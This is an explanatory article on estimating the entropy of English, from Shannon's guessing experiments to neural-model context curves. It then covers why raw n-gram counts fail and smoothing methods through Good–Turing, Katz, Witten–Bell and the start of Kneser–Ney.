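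Shannon published bounds of 1.3 and 0.6 after smoothing the data by averaging the small counts in groups, but he didn't specify the groups for this test. Averaging the counts for guesses 3 to 7 and for guesses 8 to 14, for example, gives 1.33 and 0.64, which round to his figures. Mahoney's heavier smoothing gives 1.43 and 0.68, so the choice of smoothing alone can move the upper bound by almost 0.2 bits.

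The bounds for shorter contexts show how noisy the data are.

| Letters known | Right at first guess, per 100 | Upper bound in bits | Lower bound in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.2 | 4.03 | 3.19 |
| 1 | 29.2 | 3.42 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 36 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 47 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 58 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 48 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 66 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 14 | 60 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| about 100 | 80 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Shannon proved that, for an ideal guesser, neither bound can rise as the context grows. Yet the upper bound rises from 2.2 bits with five known letters to 2.8 with six, then drops to 1.8. With two letters known it is 3.0, slightly below the 3.1 that Shannon had calculated for F₃ from frequency tables. The longest test had only 100 trials, so its 80 correct first guesses have a standard error of 4.

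Another weakness is that Shannon's guessing experiment had only one subject, his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). She was also not an ideal guesser. A person who tries letters in the wrong order needs more guesses, which raises the calculated lower bound, possibly above the true entropy. Shannon knew this, but rough calculations that he didn't publish persuaded him that the slack in the bound more than made up for human error.

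Mahoney estimated where the true value lies between the bounds by having a computer program play the guessing game. The program's probabilities were known, so its cross-entropy could be compared with the bounds calculated from its guess numbers. On the first 10,000 characters of Thomas Hardy's *Far from the Madding Crowd*, the cross-entropy lay 91% of the way from the lower bound to the upper. On the whole novel, which gave the program more text to learn from, it lay 63% of the way. Mahoney assumed that the figure would be below 60% for a predictor as good as a person, and concluded that the entropy of English is 1.1 bits per character or less. The trend is clear, but the program used only five characters of context, and its behaviour is weak evidence about how people predict whole words.

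### More guessers

Small replications gave higher entropy estimates than Shannon's. Ren and colleagues list one by Jamison and Jamison, which found upper bounds of 1.63 and 1.67 bits per letter for its two subjects with 100 letters of context. In another, by Moradi and colleagues, one subject's estimate levelled off at about 1.6 bits after 32 letters, and estimates for eight subjects reading four books ranged from 1.62 to 3.00 bits.

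Ren and colleagues recruited 683 people through Amazon's crowdsourcing service and collected 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. First-guess accuracy kept improving up to 100 characters of context, where it approached 80%, much like Shannon's result. The lowest upper bound from all the data was 1.41 bits, at 70 characters. For their final estimate of 1.22 bits, they dropped the worst-performing half of the sessions and extended a curve to infinite context.

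Discarding poor sessions can greatly lower the result, as a Ukrainian replication shows. In *Entropy of Ukrainian*, Lavreniuk, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) had 184 volunteers guess letters in news sentences with 70 to 110 characters of context. They first removed suspiciously good sessions, since some participants had looked the sentences up online. The calculated upper bound was 1.83 bits with all remaining sessions, 1.38 without the worst half, 1.20 without the worst 65%, and 0.33 without the worst 90%. They chose the 65% cutoff. Discarding poor sessions removes bored volunteers, but it also removes unlucky guesses and difficult sentences. Shannon's proof covers a guesser's complete record, so the trimmed figures are estimates, not upper bounds.

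Their lower figure of 0.60 matches Shannon's but comes from a different formula, Σ q_i log₂ i, which never gives a higher result than his. Applied to Shannon's 100-letter test, it gives 0.41.

### Bets instead of guesses

A guess number reveals which letter the subject thought most likely, but not by how much. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King removed this limitation by having people bet. The gambler divides a stake among the 27 symbols before each letter, and the fraction placed on the correct letter pays 27 times its value. If b is the fraction placed on each letter that actually occurs, capital that starts at 1 grows after n letters to

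S_n = 27ⁿ × b₁ × b₂ × … × b_n

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

−(1/n) Σ log₂ b_i = log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S_n

The left-hand side is the gambler's cross-entropy, with bets in place of probabilities, so it is an upper bound on the entropy, on average over long texts, even if the gambler doesn't bet ideally. A gambler who spreads the money evenly keeps the same capital and gets 4.75 bits. A gambler at 1.3 bits multiplies the capital by about 11 with each letter, and would have 10⁷⁸ times the original amount after 75 letters.

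Ren and colleagues describe two experiments. In the first, 12 subjects bet on passages of up to 75 characters from the Jefferson biography, and their bounds ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. In the second, two subjects bet on 220 characters of a popular psychology book and scored 1.26 and 1.30. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives the combined estimate for the Jefferson text as 1.25 bits, while Mahoney gives it as 1.3. Combining the bets helps because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so a gambler who averages everyone's bets does at least as well as the group's members do on average.

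Mahoney points out that people bet too much on unlikely events, which makes the estimate too high. Betting is also exhausting. When Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before the end.

### A trigram model as the gambler

In 1992 Brown and colleagues used a word trigram model in place of the human gambler. They estimated its probabilities from 583 million words of news, office correspondence, legal depositions, parliamentary debates and novels, then measured its cross-entropy on the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 samples of American prose with 5.96 million characters. Because a computer doesn't tire, they could use much more text than earlier studies, which had tested people on a few hundred letters at most.

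The model had to predict all 95 printable characters, including capitals, digits and punctuation. It generated a sequence of words and punctuation marks from a vocabulary of 293,181, then spelled, capitalised and spaced them. Choosing the sequence accounted for 1.61 bits per character, spelling for 0.08, capitalisation for 0.04 and spacing for 0.02, for a total of 1.75. Almost all the uncertainty therefore lay in the choice of words. Better prediction of how unknown words are spelled could have reduced the total by no more than about 0.04 bits.

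This bound is higher than those from human subjects, but it is statistically much more reliable. Brown and colleagues thought that people probably predict English better than their model. They called the trigram model "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view, because it captures local word order by counting many examples and misses meaning, discourse and the grammar of whole sentences. They invited others to improve on their bound of 1.75.

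### Hilberg's conjecture

All these experiments used finite contexts, and Shannon's readers generally took his curve to be levelling off near one bit. In 1990 the German engineer Wolfgang Hilberg replotted the curve on logarithmic axes. Dębowski (2011) recounts in *Excess entropy in natural language* that about a dozen points fell on a roughly straight line, and that Hilberg conjectured that the entropy of a block of n characters grows in proportion to √n, however large n becomes.

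If a block of n characters has entropy A√n, one more character adds about A/(2√n) bits, which is the uncertainty about that character. Four times as much context would halve the uncertainty, and with unlimited context it would fall to zero. English would then have an entropy rate of zero, meaning that the entire past would determine the next letter. Dębowski considers this unrealistic, though he adds that he may be wrong. We can't tell whether the entropy rate is zero from a dozen noisy data points with contexts of at most 100 letters.

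A weaker version of the conjecture avoids this consequence. Suppose that the entropy of a block is

H(n) = hn + An^β, with β between 0 and 1

The first term stands for choices that remain unpredictable at any length. The information that one block of n characters gives about the next is twice the entropy of a single block minus the entropy of both together:

2H(n) − H(2n) = A(2 − 2^β) n^β

The terms in h cancel, so the shared information can grow without limit even if the entropy rate h is well above zero. The uncertainty about the next character still keeps falling towards h, by ever smaller amounts. Dębowski suggests that such growth could occur because texts describe a vast number of facts and return to them repeatedly. For example, someone who has read more of a novel can recognise more of the facts that recur.

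Either version would rule out a perfect n-gram model of any fixed order. In an n-gram source, the past affects the future only through the last n−1 symbols, which can carry at most (n−1) log₂ 27 bits with a 27-symbol alphabet. For a letter trigram source the limit is 9.5 bits, however long the blocks are. The shared information can exceed this limit if the reader has to learn the source's probabilities from the text, because a longer first block teaches more about them. But *Is Natural Language a Perigraphic Process?* shows that for a fixed order and alphabet, the shared information still grows no faster than the logarithm of the block length, which is eventually slower than growth as any power of that length.

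If English were exactly an n-gram source, F_N would stop falling at N = n. If F_N keeps falling beyond that, someone who knows more of the preceding text can predict the next symbol better than any model restricted to the last n−1 symbols.

### Ten thousand characters of context

Experiments with human subjects can't show how predictable English is after thousands of characters of context, but neural language models can process contexts of that length. Scheibner and colleagues measured the average code length (cross-entropy) of a token at a given amount of context and converted it to bits per character. They used four transformers: OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2 (about 1 billion parameters each), Qwen3 (8 billion), and a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained themselves on far less data. Their nine collections of text consisted of web pages, two versions of Wikipedia, BBC news, stories, summaries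 and analyses of stories, and two sets of poems.

For web pages, they averaged over 30,000 strings of 4,096 tokens, or nearly 20,000 characters each. The code lengths were within Shannon's bounds with 100 characters of context, and they kept falling slowly, without levelling off, up to about 10,000 characters, the longest contexts examined. Beyond 1,000 characters, three of the four models agreed almost perfectly. The fourth, trained on less data, behaved similarly but less well. Surprisingly, the models differed most below 100 characters, where spelling and grammar ought to matter most.

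Roughly half of the fall in average entropy comes from a growing share of tokens that become almost certain as the context gets longer. The rest comes from a slow improvement in the other predictions. While the study's own model was training, its code lengths for short contexts soon approached their final values, whereas those for long contexts took much longer to improve.

There is less evidence for the higher code lengths of poems and their apparent plateau. The poetry strings were about 8,000 characters long, half the length of the others, and there were far fewer of them. Scheibner and colleagues also leave open whether poetry is inherently harder to predict or just less like the text the models were trained on.

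They argue that if dependence between characters had a maximum range R, the curve would be flat beyond R. For prose, the curve keeps falling, which suggests direct dependence across nearly 10,000 characters. They also discuss an alternative, in which every part of a document depends on a shared hidden property, such as its topic, and more text helps a model identify it. Such a document could have only local dependence once the topic was fixed. A fixed n-gram model would be at a similar disadvantage under either explanation, because a few preceding words reveal less about the topic than several pages do.

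### What the curves bound and what they leave open

At each context length, the measured code length is an upper bound on the entropy of that kind of text, apart from sampling error, as long as the model has not already seen the text. A falling bound does not prove that the entropy itself keeps falling, because the model may, for instance, make poor use of short contexts and need several pages to adjust to a writer's style.

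Two other explanations are possible. Scheibner and colleagues took their web strings from near the beginnings of pages, so a character with more context was also further into its page, where the text may be more repetitive. They also trained their own model on a filtered subset of the collection that the web test pages came from. A model that had memorised a page would become more certain as it processed more of it, which matches the curves. The Wikipedia tests reduce the first problem, because long articles supplied several strings from different places. The BBC articles address the second, because they are dated, which makes it possible to choose ones published after a model was trained.

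Scheibner and colleagues also looked for long-range structure without using a language model. They counted how often each pair of characters occurred a given distance apart, and used the counts to calculate how much one character reveals about the other. On web pages, a small amount of information remained at distances of thousands of characters, and it declined roughly as a power of the distance. On Wikipedia, it dropped more abruptly after about 1,000 characters. Distant characters are therefore correlated, but they may not depend on each other directly. For example, if some pages consist largely of numbers, a digit near the top makes a digit near the bottom more likely, even if neither affects the other.

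Beyond 10,000 characters, the curves have to be extrapolated. The measured decline is much slower than Hilberg's square-root law predicts, and it is compatible with a limit above zero. De Giuli (2026), in *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model*, fitted the same curves with a formula that includes such a limit and obtained 0.69 to 0.84 bits per character for prose and 1.20 for poetry. The fits are good over most of the range, but De Giuli read the data off the published graphs and adjusted some of the fits by hand. For Llama and Qwen, the measured curves were still falling at the longest contexts, where the fitted curves had begun to flatten. These results are also consistent with the weaker version of Hilberg's conjecture, which allows the curve to keep falling indefinitely toward a positive limit.

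Better models also keep lowering the upper bound at short contexts. Lavreniuk and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 models on their Ukrainian sentences, all published after the models were trained. The code length fell from 0.98 bits per character with 1 billion parameters to 0.72 with 27 billion, well below the 1.20 of the selected human guessers, even though the models also had to predict capitals and punctuation. They suspected that the models were overfitted to news, but a model that is unusually good at news still gives a valid upper bound for news it has not seen.

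The estimated predictability of English varies with the kind of writing. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to estimate cross-entropy for four kinds of English. Children's stories had the lowest values, general fiction had higher ones and modern poetry had the highest. The average for 925 stories from Reddit was 2.56 nats per token, which is between 0.9 and 1.2 bits per character at the three to four characters per token that they assume.

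## Why do raw counts fail as n grows?

A larger n gives the model more context, which makes English more predictable, but raw counts can use a context only if the training text contains examples of it. These examples quickly become scarce as n grows. A vocabulary of V tokens has Vⁿ possible n-grams, so each extra token of context multiplies their number by V, while a text of T tokens contains only T − n + 1 n-grams, including repeats.

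The table shows the mismatch for a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of five trillion tokens. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) gives 30,000 to 100,000 as the usual vocabulary range for large language models. The text is as long as the one Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) indexed for *Infini-gram*, a search engine for n-gram counts.

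| n | Possible n-grams | Largest share that five trillion tokens could contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | all |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | all |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 4% |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1.25 million |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 in 62 billion |

Most of these sequences are nonsense, such as "of of of", so their absence from the training text does no harm. Raw counts fail on sequences that people do write but that the training text happens not to contain.

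### Why so many n-grams are rare

Zipf's law makes such gaps common. Under Shannon's formula (0.1 divided by a word's rank), the two most common words make up 10% and 5% of a text. If words followed one another independently, the first would come right before the second about once every 200 words. Two words ranked near 1,000 would appear together in a given order only about once every 100 million words. Real words are not independent, but the imbalance remains. Much of any additional text repeats common sequences, and the rest is spread over a very large number of rare ones.

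The law also predicts how many items occur only once in a text. Suppose the item at rank k occurs C/k times, rounded down. Then C distinct items occur at least once and C/r occur at least r times, so the share that occur exactly r times is 1/r − 1/(r+1), as *Types, Tokens, and Hapaxes* (2019) shows. Half of all distinct items occur once, a sixth twice and a twelfth three times. Real word counts can differ considerably from these predictions, according to *Corrections of Zipf's and Heaps' Laws Derived from Hapax Rate Models* (2023). For longer n-grams, the share that occur once is higher.

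*Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, by Brown, deSouza and colleagues at IBM, reports the best-known counts. They come from a sample of 366 million words with a vocabulary of 260,741.

| | Possible | Seen | Seen exactly once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigrams | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 14.5 million | 8.0 million (56%) |
| Trigrams | 1.8 × 10¹⁶ | 75.3 million | 53.7 million (71%) |

Prediction depends on how often new text contains an n-gram that the training text lacked. In the *Wall Street Journal*, 41.4% of the trigrams in new text were missing from 40 million words of training text. *Similarity-Based Estimation of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* cites the speech researcher Doug Paul for this figure, and *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* adds that the vocabulary was only 20,000 words. A larger vocabulary would presumably have raised the share. The IBM group expected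 shares of 14.7% for trigrams and 2.2% for bigrams after training on 366 million words, but they calculated these from the training counts and did not measure them on new text.

Raw bigram counts also fail in smaller collections. Dagan, Lee and Pereira, in *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities*, cite an experiment on a million-word collection of British English, in which 12% of the bigrams in one quarter of the text did not occur in the other three quarters.

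With far larger collections, the problem starts at longer n-grams but does not disappear. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, searched the Pile, a training collection of 334 billion tokens, for n-grams from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after it was compiled. They found that 5% of the bigrams and 98% of the 10-grams did not appear in the Pile. On average, the longest run of tokens immediately before a given position in these documents that also occurred in the Pile was 4.7 tokens long.

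### One zero makes the loss infinite

The toy corpus ("the cat sat . the cat ran . the dog sat .") lacks the bigram "dog ran", so the raw-count bigram model gives "the dog ran ." probability zero. The loss for "ran" is −log₂ 0, which is infinite. One unseen n-gram therefore makes the average loss over an entire test text infinite, however good the other predictions are. If unseen n-grams occurred independently at the IBM group's rate of 14.7%, only about one 20-word sentence in 24 would contain none. With longer contexts, the denominator can also be zero. A trigram model predicting the token after "dog ran" must divide 0 by 0, so it has no estimate.

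A zero probability rules out a word that could occur. In Goodman's example, a training corpus contains "party on" 20 times but never "party on Tuesday". A speech recogniser that used raw-count probabilities could never transcribe "Tuesday" after "party on", no matter how clearly someone said it.

### Rare n-grams that did occur get too much

Probabilities must sum to 1, so if unseen n-grams get zero probability, the n-grams that did occur must together get more than their true share. The excess is proportionally largest for the rarest n-grams, because a corpus contains, by chance, only a few of the many rare phrases it could have contained. Goodman gives the example of "party on" occurring 20 times, once in the phrase "party on Stan Chen's birthday". The raw-count estimate for "Stan" after "party on" is then 1/20, which is far too high.

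As n grows, more of the counts are accidents of this kind, and the model fits its training text better but predicts other text worse. The toy corpus is large enough to show this overfitting. To avoid infinities, the last column of the table uses a crude estimate that mixes 90% of the raw-count estimate with 10% of a uniform guess among the six types, and guesses uniformly if the context has no recorded successor. The new text is "the dog ran .", placed directly after the corpus.

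| n | Loss on the corpus, raw counts | Loss on new text, raw counts | Loss on new text, patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.46 | 2.79 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 0.43 | infinite | 1.95 |
| 3 | 0.40 | infinite | 2.43 |
| 4 | 0.00 | infinite | 4.25 |

(All losses are in bits per token. On the corpus, the average covers only tokens with a full context.)

At n = 4, every three-token context in the corpus has exactly one successor, so the model has in effect memorised the text and its loss on the corpus is zero. On the new sentence, it does worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 2.58 bits per token. It has no usable context for two of the four tokens, and for the other two it assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong token. The bigram model does best because its contexts are informative and most of them recur. With more text the best n would be higher, but the raw-count estimate would still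 fail once n was large enough.

### Good–Turing estimation

To repair the estimates, we need to know how much probability the unseen n-grams should have. We can estimate this from the corpus itself, even though it doesn't contain them, using a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953.

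The method uses counts of counts. Let n_r be the number of distinct items that occur exactly r times in a sample of N, so that n₁ is the number seen once. Good–Turing estimation then consists of two formulas:

total probability of all unseen items ≈ n₁/N

r* = (r+1) n_{r+1} / n_r

The adjusted count r* replaces the raw count r, so an item seen r times gets probability r*/N instead of r/N.

Both formulas follow from leaving one item out, an argument that Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) set out in *Just Wing It*. Take one item out of the sample and pretend that it is the next observation. It will be new, compared with the N − 1 items that remain, only if it was the sole example of its kind. There are n₁ such items, so n₁ of the N possible removals produce a novelty, and n₁/N estimates how often the next observation will be new. (Strictly, this is the estimate for a sample of N −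 1, but one item makes little difference in a large sample.)

The same experiment gives r*. The removed item has r copies among the remaining ones if it had r + 1 in the full sample. There are n_{r+1} distinct items with that count, and each has r + 1 copies that could be removed, so this happens in (r+1)n_{r+1} of the N possible removals. That fraction is the total probability of all items seen r times. Dividing it equally among the n_r distinct items gives each one (r+1)n_{r+1}/(n_r N), or r*/N.

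If the observations are independent, the total estimates are reliable whatever the underlying probabilities are. Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, proves that the mean squared error of the estimated total for items seen r times shrinks at least as fast as 1/N, for any fixed r ≥ 1. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (Feldman, Kale and colleagues, 2026) develops the general reason, which is stability. Deleting one observation barely changes which items count as unseen, so the reduced sample is a good substitute for the full one.

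In *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, Church and Gale tested the formulas on 44 million words of Associated Press news from 1988. They assigned bigrams alternately to two halves, calculated r* from the first half, and counted how often the same bigrams occurred in the second.

| Count in the first half | Good–Turing r* | Average count in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000128 | 0.0000127 |
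| 1 | 0.446 | 0.448 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.24 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4.19 | 4.22 |

The count of a bigram seen once should thus have been cut by more than half. Bigrams absent from the first half occurred 2,046,125 times in the second. The estimate of that total, n₁, was 2,053,146, about a third of one percent too high.

This was a favourable test because the two halves came from the same articles. Church and Gale interleaved them because they had found that samples from two half-year periods were quite different. New text usually differs from the training text at least as much as one half-year of news differs from another, and Good–Turing estimation does not account for this difference.

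Words also tend to cluster, which violates the assumption of independence. Pananjady and colleagues give an extreme case, a source that usually repeats its last symbol and only occasionally picks a new one at random from a huge alphabet. If it picks a new one one-tenth of the time, most symbols arrive in runs, so few occur exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen probability averages at most 10%. The true probability is above 75% if the alphabet is large enough compared with the sample. A name that recurs throughout one article has a similar but milder effect. Pananjady and colleagues propose leaving out a whole window of neighbouring items, not just one, before checking whether an item is new.

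### Why the counts of counts need smoothing

On the toy bigrams, the method breaks down in another way. Five bigrams occur once ("cat sat", "cat ran", "ran .", "the dog" and "dog sat") and three occur twice ("the cat", "sat ." and ". the"). So n₁ = 5, n₂ = 3 and N = 11, and the unseen bigrams get a total of 5/11, or 45%. With 28 of the 36 possible bigrams unseen, that is not absurd. The adjusted counts are:

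1* = 2 × 3/5 = 1.2

2* = 3 × 0/3 = 0

The adjusted count for bigrams seen once is 1.2, which is higher than the raw count of 1, although the adjustment was meant to take probability away from them. Bigrams seen twice get an adjusted count of zero because no bigram occurs three times, so "the cat", one of the most common bigrams in the corpus, now has probability zero. The totals still balance, since 5 × 1.2 + 3 × 0 = 6, which is what remains of the 11 after 5 have gone to the unseen bigrams.

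The theorem behind r* uses the expected values of n_r and n_{r+1}, which are their averages over many samples of the same size. One sample gives only the observed values, which are mostly noise when they are small. Even in large samples, they are small at high counts. A corpus may contain one bigram that occurs 4,000 times and none that occurs 4,001 times, which would make the adjusted count of that very common bigram zero.

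An adjusted count above 1 for items seen once can also reflect a real property of the data. In *Good-Turing Frequency Estimation Without Tears*, Gale and Sampson (1995) explain that it suggests a closed class, most of whose members are already in the sample. The IBM group's single-word counts fit this. The group fixed the vocabulary in advance, and 36,789 of its words occurred once and 20,269 twice, so 1* is 1.10. The sample is far from containing every trigram, and 1* for trigrams is 0.34, so the raw count of a trigram seen once is about three times too high.

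Gale and Sampson smooth the counts of counts before applying the formula. They first spread each n_r over the gaps beside it, so that an isolated high count counts as a fraction of an item. They then plot the results against r on logarithmic scales, where language data usually fall near a straight line, and read the expected values off the line. For the lowest counts, where n_r is large and reliable, they keep the observed values until the two methods stop giving significantly different answers. Finally, they rescale the probabilities of the seen items so that all the probabilities sum to 1. On 20 artificial texts of 100,000 words with known probabilities, the typical error for items seen zero to ten times was about 15%.

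If the line has slope b, the adjusted count is r × (1 + 1/r)^(1+b), which is below r only if b is below −1. Gale and Sampson write that any downward slope is enough, but the slopes they found in real data lay between −1 and −2, where the formula does lower the count. The toy corpus's eleven bigrams are too few for the method. They supply just two points, and the line through them has a slope of −0.74, so 1* is still 1.2 after smoothing.

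Good–Turing estimation gives only the total probability of unseen n-grams, even when the counts of counts are good. It does not determine how to divide that total between "dog ran" and "dog the". Katz smoothing, for example, uses shorter contexts to divide it.

### How much text would be enough?

A result by Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, shows how much text it takes to learn an n-gram source if we know nothing about it except its order and its alphabet. They looked for the method of estimation whose worst case is least bad. The worst case is the source on which the method's expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by the most. With V symbols and T tokens of text, the excess for the best method is, up to a constant factor that depends on n,

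(Vⁿ/T) × log(T/Vⁿ)

The formula holds for bigram sources with at least three symbols and for higher-order sources with at least two, once the text length T is sufficiently larger than Vⁿ, the number of possible n-grams. Halving the excess then takes somewhat more than twice as much text. The formula includes a logarithm because some sources can stay in one state for very long stretches. Han and colleagues show that the excess is at most of order V²/T for large classes of bigram sources that move between states more freely.

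A letter trigram model with 27 symbols has Vⁿ = 19,683 possible trigrams, and a single novel contains many times that number of letters. A trigram model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion possible trigrams, which is 25 times the five trillion tokens in the first table.

Yet word trigram models trained on far less text predict English usefully. The theorem does not rule this out, because its worst case includes sources in which every context has its own unrelated probabilities. In English, what follows "on Monday" is much like what follows "on Tuesday", and a two-word context usually shares some likely successors with its last word alone. Kong and colleagues also object that bounds of this kind ignore how highly structured the probabilities of real text are. A model can learn from less text only if it assumes some such structure, and the raw-count estimate assumes only that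 the context is limited.

Each additional token of context requires 50,000 times as much text, so without further assumptions, the longest context that counting can support grows only with the logarithm of the amount of text. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) presents a theory in which the context length that neural models can exploit grows faster, as a power of the number of training tokens.

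## How does smoothing give probability to unseen sequences?

Every smoothing method takes some probability from n-grams that occurred in the training text and gives it to n-grams that did not. The methods differ in how much they take from each count and how they distribute it. Nearly all of them distribute it using a shorter context, because the training text may contain "ran" many times even if it never contains "dog ran".

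In the formulas below, h is the context, w is the next token, h′ is the context without its earliest token, c is the count of a sequence, and V is the vocabulary size. In a bigram model, h is a single token and h′ is empty, so P(w | h′) is P(w).

### Add-one smoothing

The simplest remedy, which goes back to Laplace, is to pretend that every possible n-gram occurred once more than it did:

P(w | h) = (c(hw) + 1) / (c(h) + V)

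The toy corpus ("the cat sat . the cat ran . the dog sat .") has six types, counting the period, and "dog" occurs once, followed by "sat". Add-one smoothing therefore raises P(ran | dog) from zero to 1/7 and lowers P(sat | dog) from 1 to 2/7.

*Language Modeling* (2016), a set of course notes, describes add-one smoothing as a flat-rate tax on every word's probability, which the model redistributes equally to all words. The rate is V/(c(h) + V), or 6/7 after "dog". With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a context that occurred 1,000 times, the rate is 98%, so only 2% of the probability still follows the counts. Adding a smaller constant lowers the rate, but every unseen word still gets the same probability after "dog", whether it is common or very rare.

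Chen and Goodman (1999), in *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, found that additive smoothing usually did much worse than even a crude mixture of long and short contexts. With a tuned constant, it matched the mixture for bigrams, but only after training on ten million sentences.

### Jelinek–Mercer interpolation

In 1980 Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed mixing the raw-count estimate with the prediction from the shorter context:

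P(w | h) = λ × c(hw)/c(h) + (1 − λ) × P(w | h′)

The model computes P(w | h′) with the same formula and a still shorter context. The chain can end in the uniform distribution 1/V, which gives every word in the vocabulary a nonzero probability. For the toy corpus, with λ = 1/2 and the chain ending at raw word frequencies, P(ran | dog) is 1/2 × 1/12 = 0.042 and P(the | dog) is 1/2 × 3/12 = 0.125, so common words now get more probability than rare ones.

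The weight λ has to be fitted on held-out text, meaning text that was not used for the counts. On the training text, λ = 1 would always fit best, because no other probabilities fit that text better than the raw counts. λ should also be larger for a context that occurred 10,000 times than for one that occurred once. A single λ for all contexts works poorly, but there is too little data to fit a separate one for each. The usual compromise is to group contexts into buckets by their counts and fit one λ per bucket.

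Within a context, though, multiplying by λ reduces every count by the same percentage. With λ = 0.8, an n-gram seen once loses 0.2 counts and one seen 100 times loses 20. In Church and Gale's experiment on news text, the right discount was about 0.55 counts for bigrams seen once and about 0.8 for those seen five times. A λ that discounts rare n-grams correctly therefore takes far too much from common ones.

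### Katz backoff

Slava Katz's method of 1987 takes its discounts from Good–Turing estimation. It has one rule for n-grams that occurred and another for those that didn't:

P(w | h) = d_r × c(hw)/c(h), if hw occurred r times, with r > 0

P(w | h) = α(h) × P(w | h′), if hw never occurred

The ratio d_r is roughly r*/r, where r* is the Good–Turing adjusted count. The factor α(h) makes the probabilities sum to 1. It equals the probability left over after discounting, divided by the total probability, given the shorter context, of the words not seen after h.

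Katz regarded large counts as reliable and left every count above some k unchanged, suggesting k = 5. This means that the smaller counts must supply all the probability for unseen n-grams. In full, the Good–Turing discounts on counts 1 to k would free Σ n_r(r − r*) counts, where n_r is the number of n-grams that occurred r times. Since n_r r* = (r+1)n_{r+1}, neighbouring terms cancel and the sum is n₁ − (k+1)n_{k+1}. That falls short of the n₁ counts that unseen n-grams should get. Katz enlarged all the discounts by the same factor to close the gap, which gives

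d_r = (r*/r − A) / (1 − A), where A = (k+1)n_{k+1}/n₁

The toy corpus is too small for this. Its adjusted count for bigrams seen once is 1.2, so "sat" would have a probability of 1.2 after "dog".

A different failure occurs in large corpora. Suppose a text contains "San" 1,000 times, followed 600 times by "Francisco" and 400 times by "Diego". Both counts are above k, so the method discounts neither, and "San Antonio" still has probability zero. Chen and Goodman patched their version by adding a few invented counts in such contexts.

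### Witten–Bell smoothing and PPM

Witten–Bell smoothing estimates the chance of a new word separately for each context, from how often a new word has already turned up there. Write N(h•) for the number of different words that followed h in the training text. Each of them was new once, so N(h•) is also the number of times something new happened after h. The method treats these events as extra counts and assigns them to the shorter context:

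P(w | h) = [c(hw) + N(h•) × P(w | h′)] / [c(h) + N(h•)]

This is Jelinek–Mercer interpolation with 1 − λ = N(h•)/(c(h) + N(h•)), and it needs no held-out text. In the toy corpus, two different words follow the three occurrences of "the", so the shorter context gets a weight of 2/5. "Sat" occurs twice and only a full stop follows it, so the weight is 1/3. In the San example, the weight is 2/1,002.

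The Witten–Bell formula comes from text compression. A PPM (prediction by partial matching) compressor predicts each character from a long context. If the character has never followed that context, the compressor encodes an escape symbol and tries a context one character shorter. The Witten–Bell weight is the probability of an escape in a PPM variant called method C. PPM is a backoff method because it uses the shorter context only after an escape. When Chen and Goodman tested the backoff and interpolated forms of Witten–Bell smoothing on words, backoff consistently did better.

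Witten–Bell smoothing reduces every count in a context by the same percentage. Chen and Goodman found that, on 75 million words of news, Witten–Bell and Jelinek–Mercer smoothing both gave considerably too much probability to trigrams with low counts.

### Absolute discounting

Hermann Ney and colleagues subtracted the same fixed amount D, between 0 and 1, from every count:

P(w | h) = max(c(hw) − D, 0)/c(h) + [D × N(h•)/c(h)] × P(w | h′)

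The expression in square brackets is the probability freed by subtracting D from the count of each of the N(h•) words that followed h. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace the idea to an experiment by Church and Gale, in which the right discount was nearly the same, roughly 0.75 to 0.8, for bigrams seen two, three or five times. A D of about 0.75 fits everything except the bigrams seen once. Ney and colleagues also gave a formula for estimating D from the training counts, D = n₁/(n₁ + 2n₂).

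With D = 0.75 on the toy corpus, P(sat | dog) is 0.25 + 0.75 × 2/12 = 0.375, and P(ran | dog) is 0.75 × 1/12 = 0.0625. The discount now takes about the right amount of probability from seen bigrams. The remaining problem is that the model divides this amount among words according to their overall frequency.

### Kneser–Ney smoothing and "San Francisco"

A model that falls back on word frequencies can give too much probability to a common word that follows few others. "Francisco" is fairly common in American newspapers, but it nearly always comes after "San". Goodman compares it with "Tuesday", which follows many different words and could well follow another. If the training text contains neither "on Francisco" nor "on Tuesday", the model will still give "Francisco" a fairly high probability after "on", because San Francisco is mentioned so often. After "San", the bigram count already predicts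 "Francisco" well, so the model doesn't need the word's overall frequency there.

In 1995 Reinhard Kneser and Ney therefore replaced the frequency of a word by the number of different words that precede it. If N(•w) is that number and N(••) is the number of distinct bigrams in the training text, then

P(w) = N(•w) / N(••)

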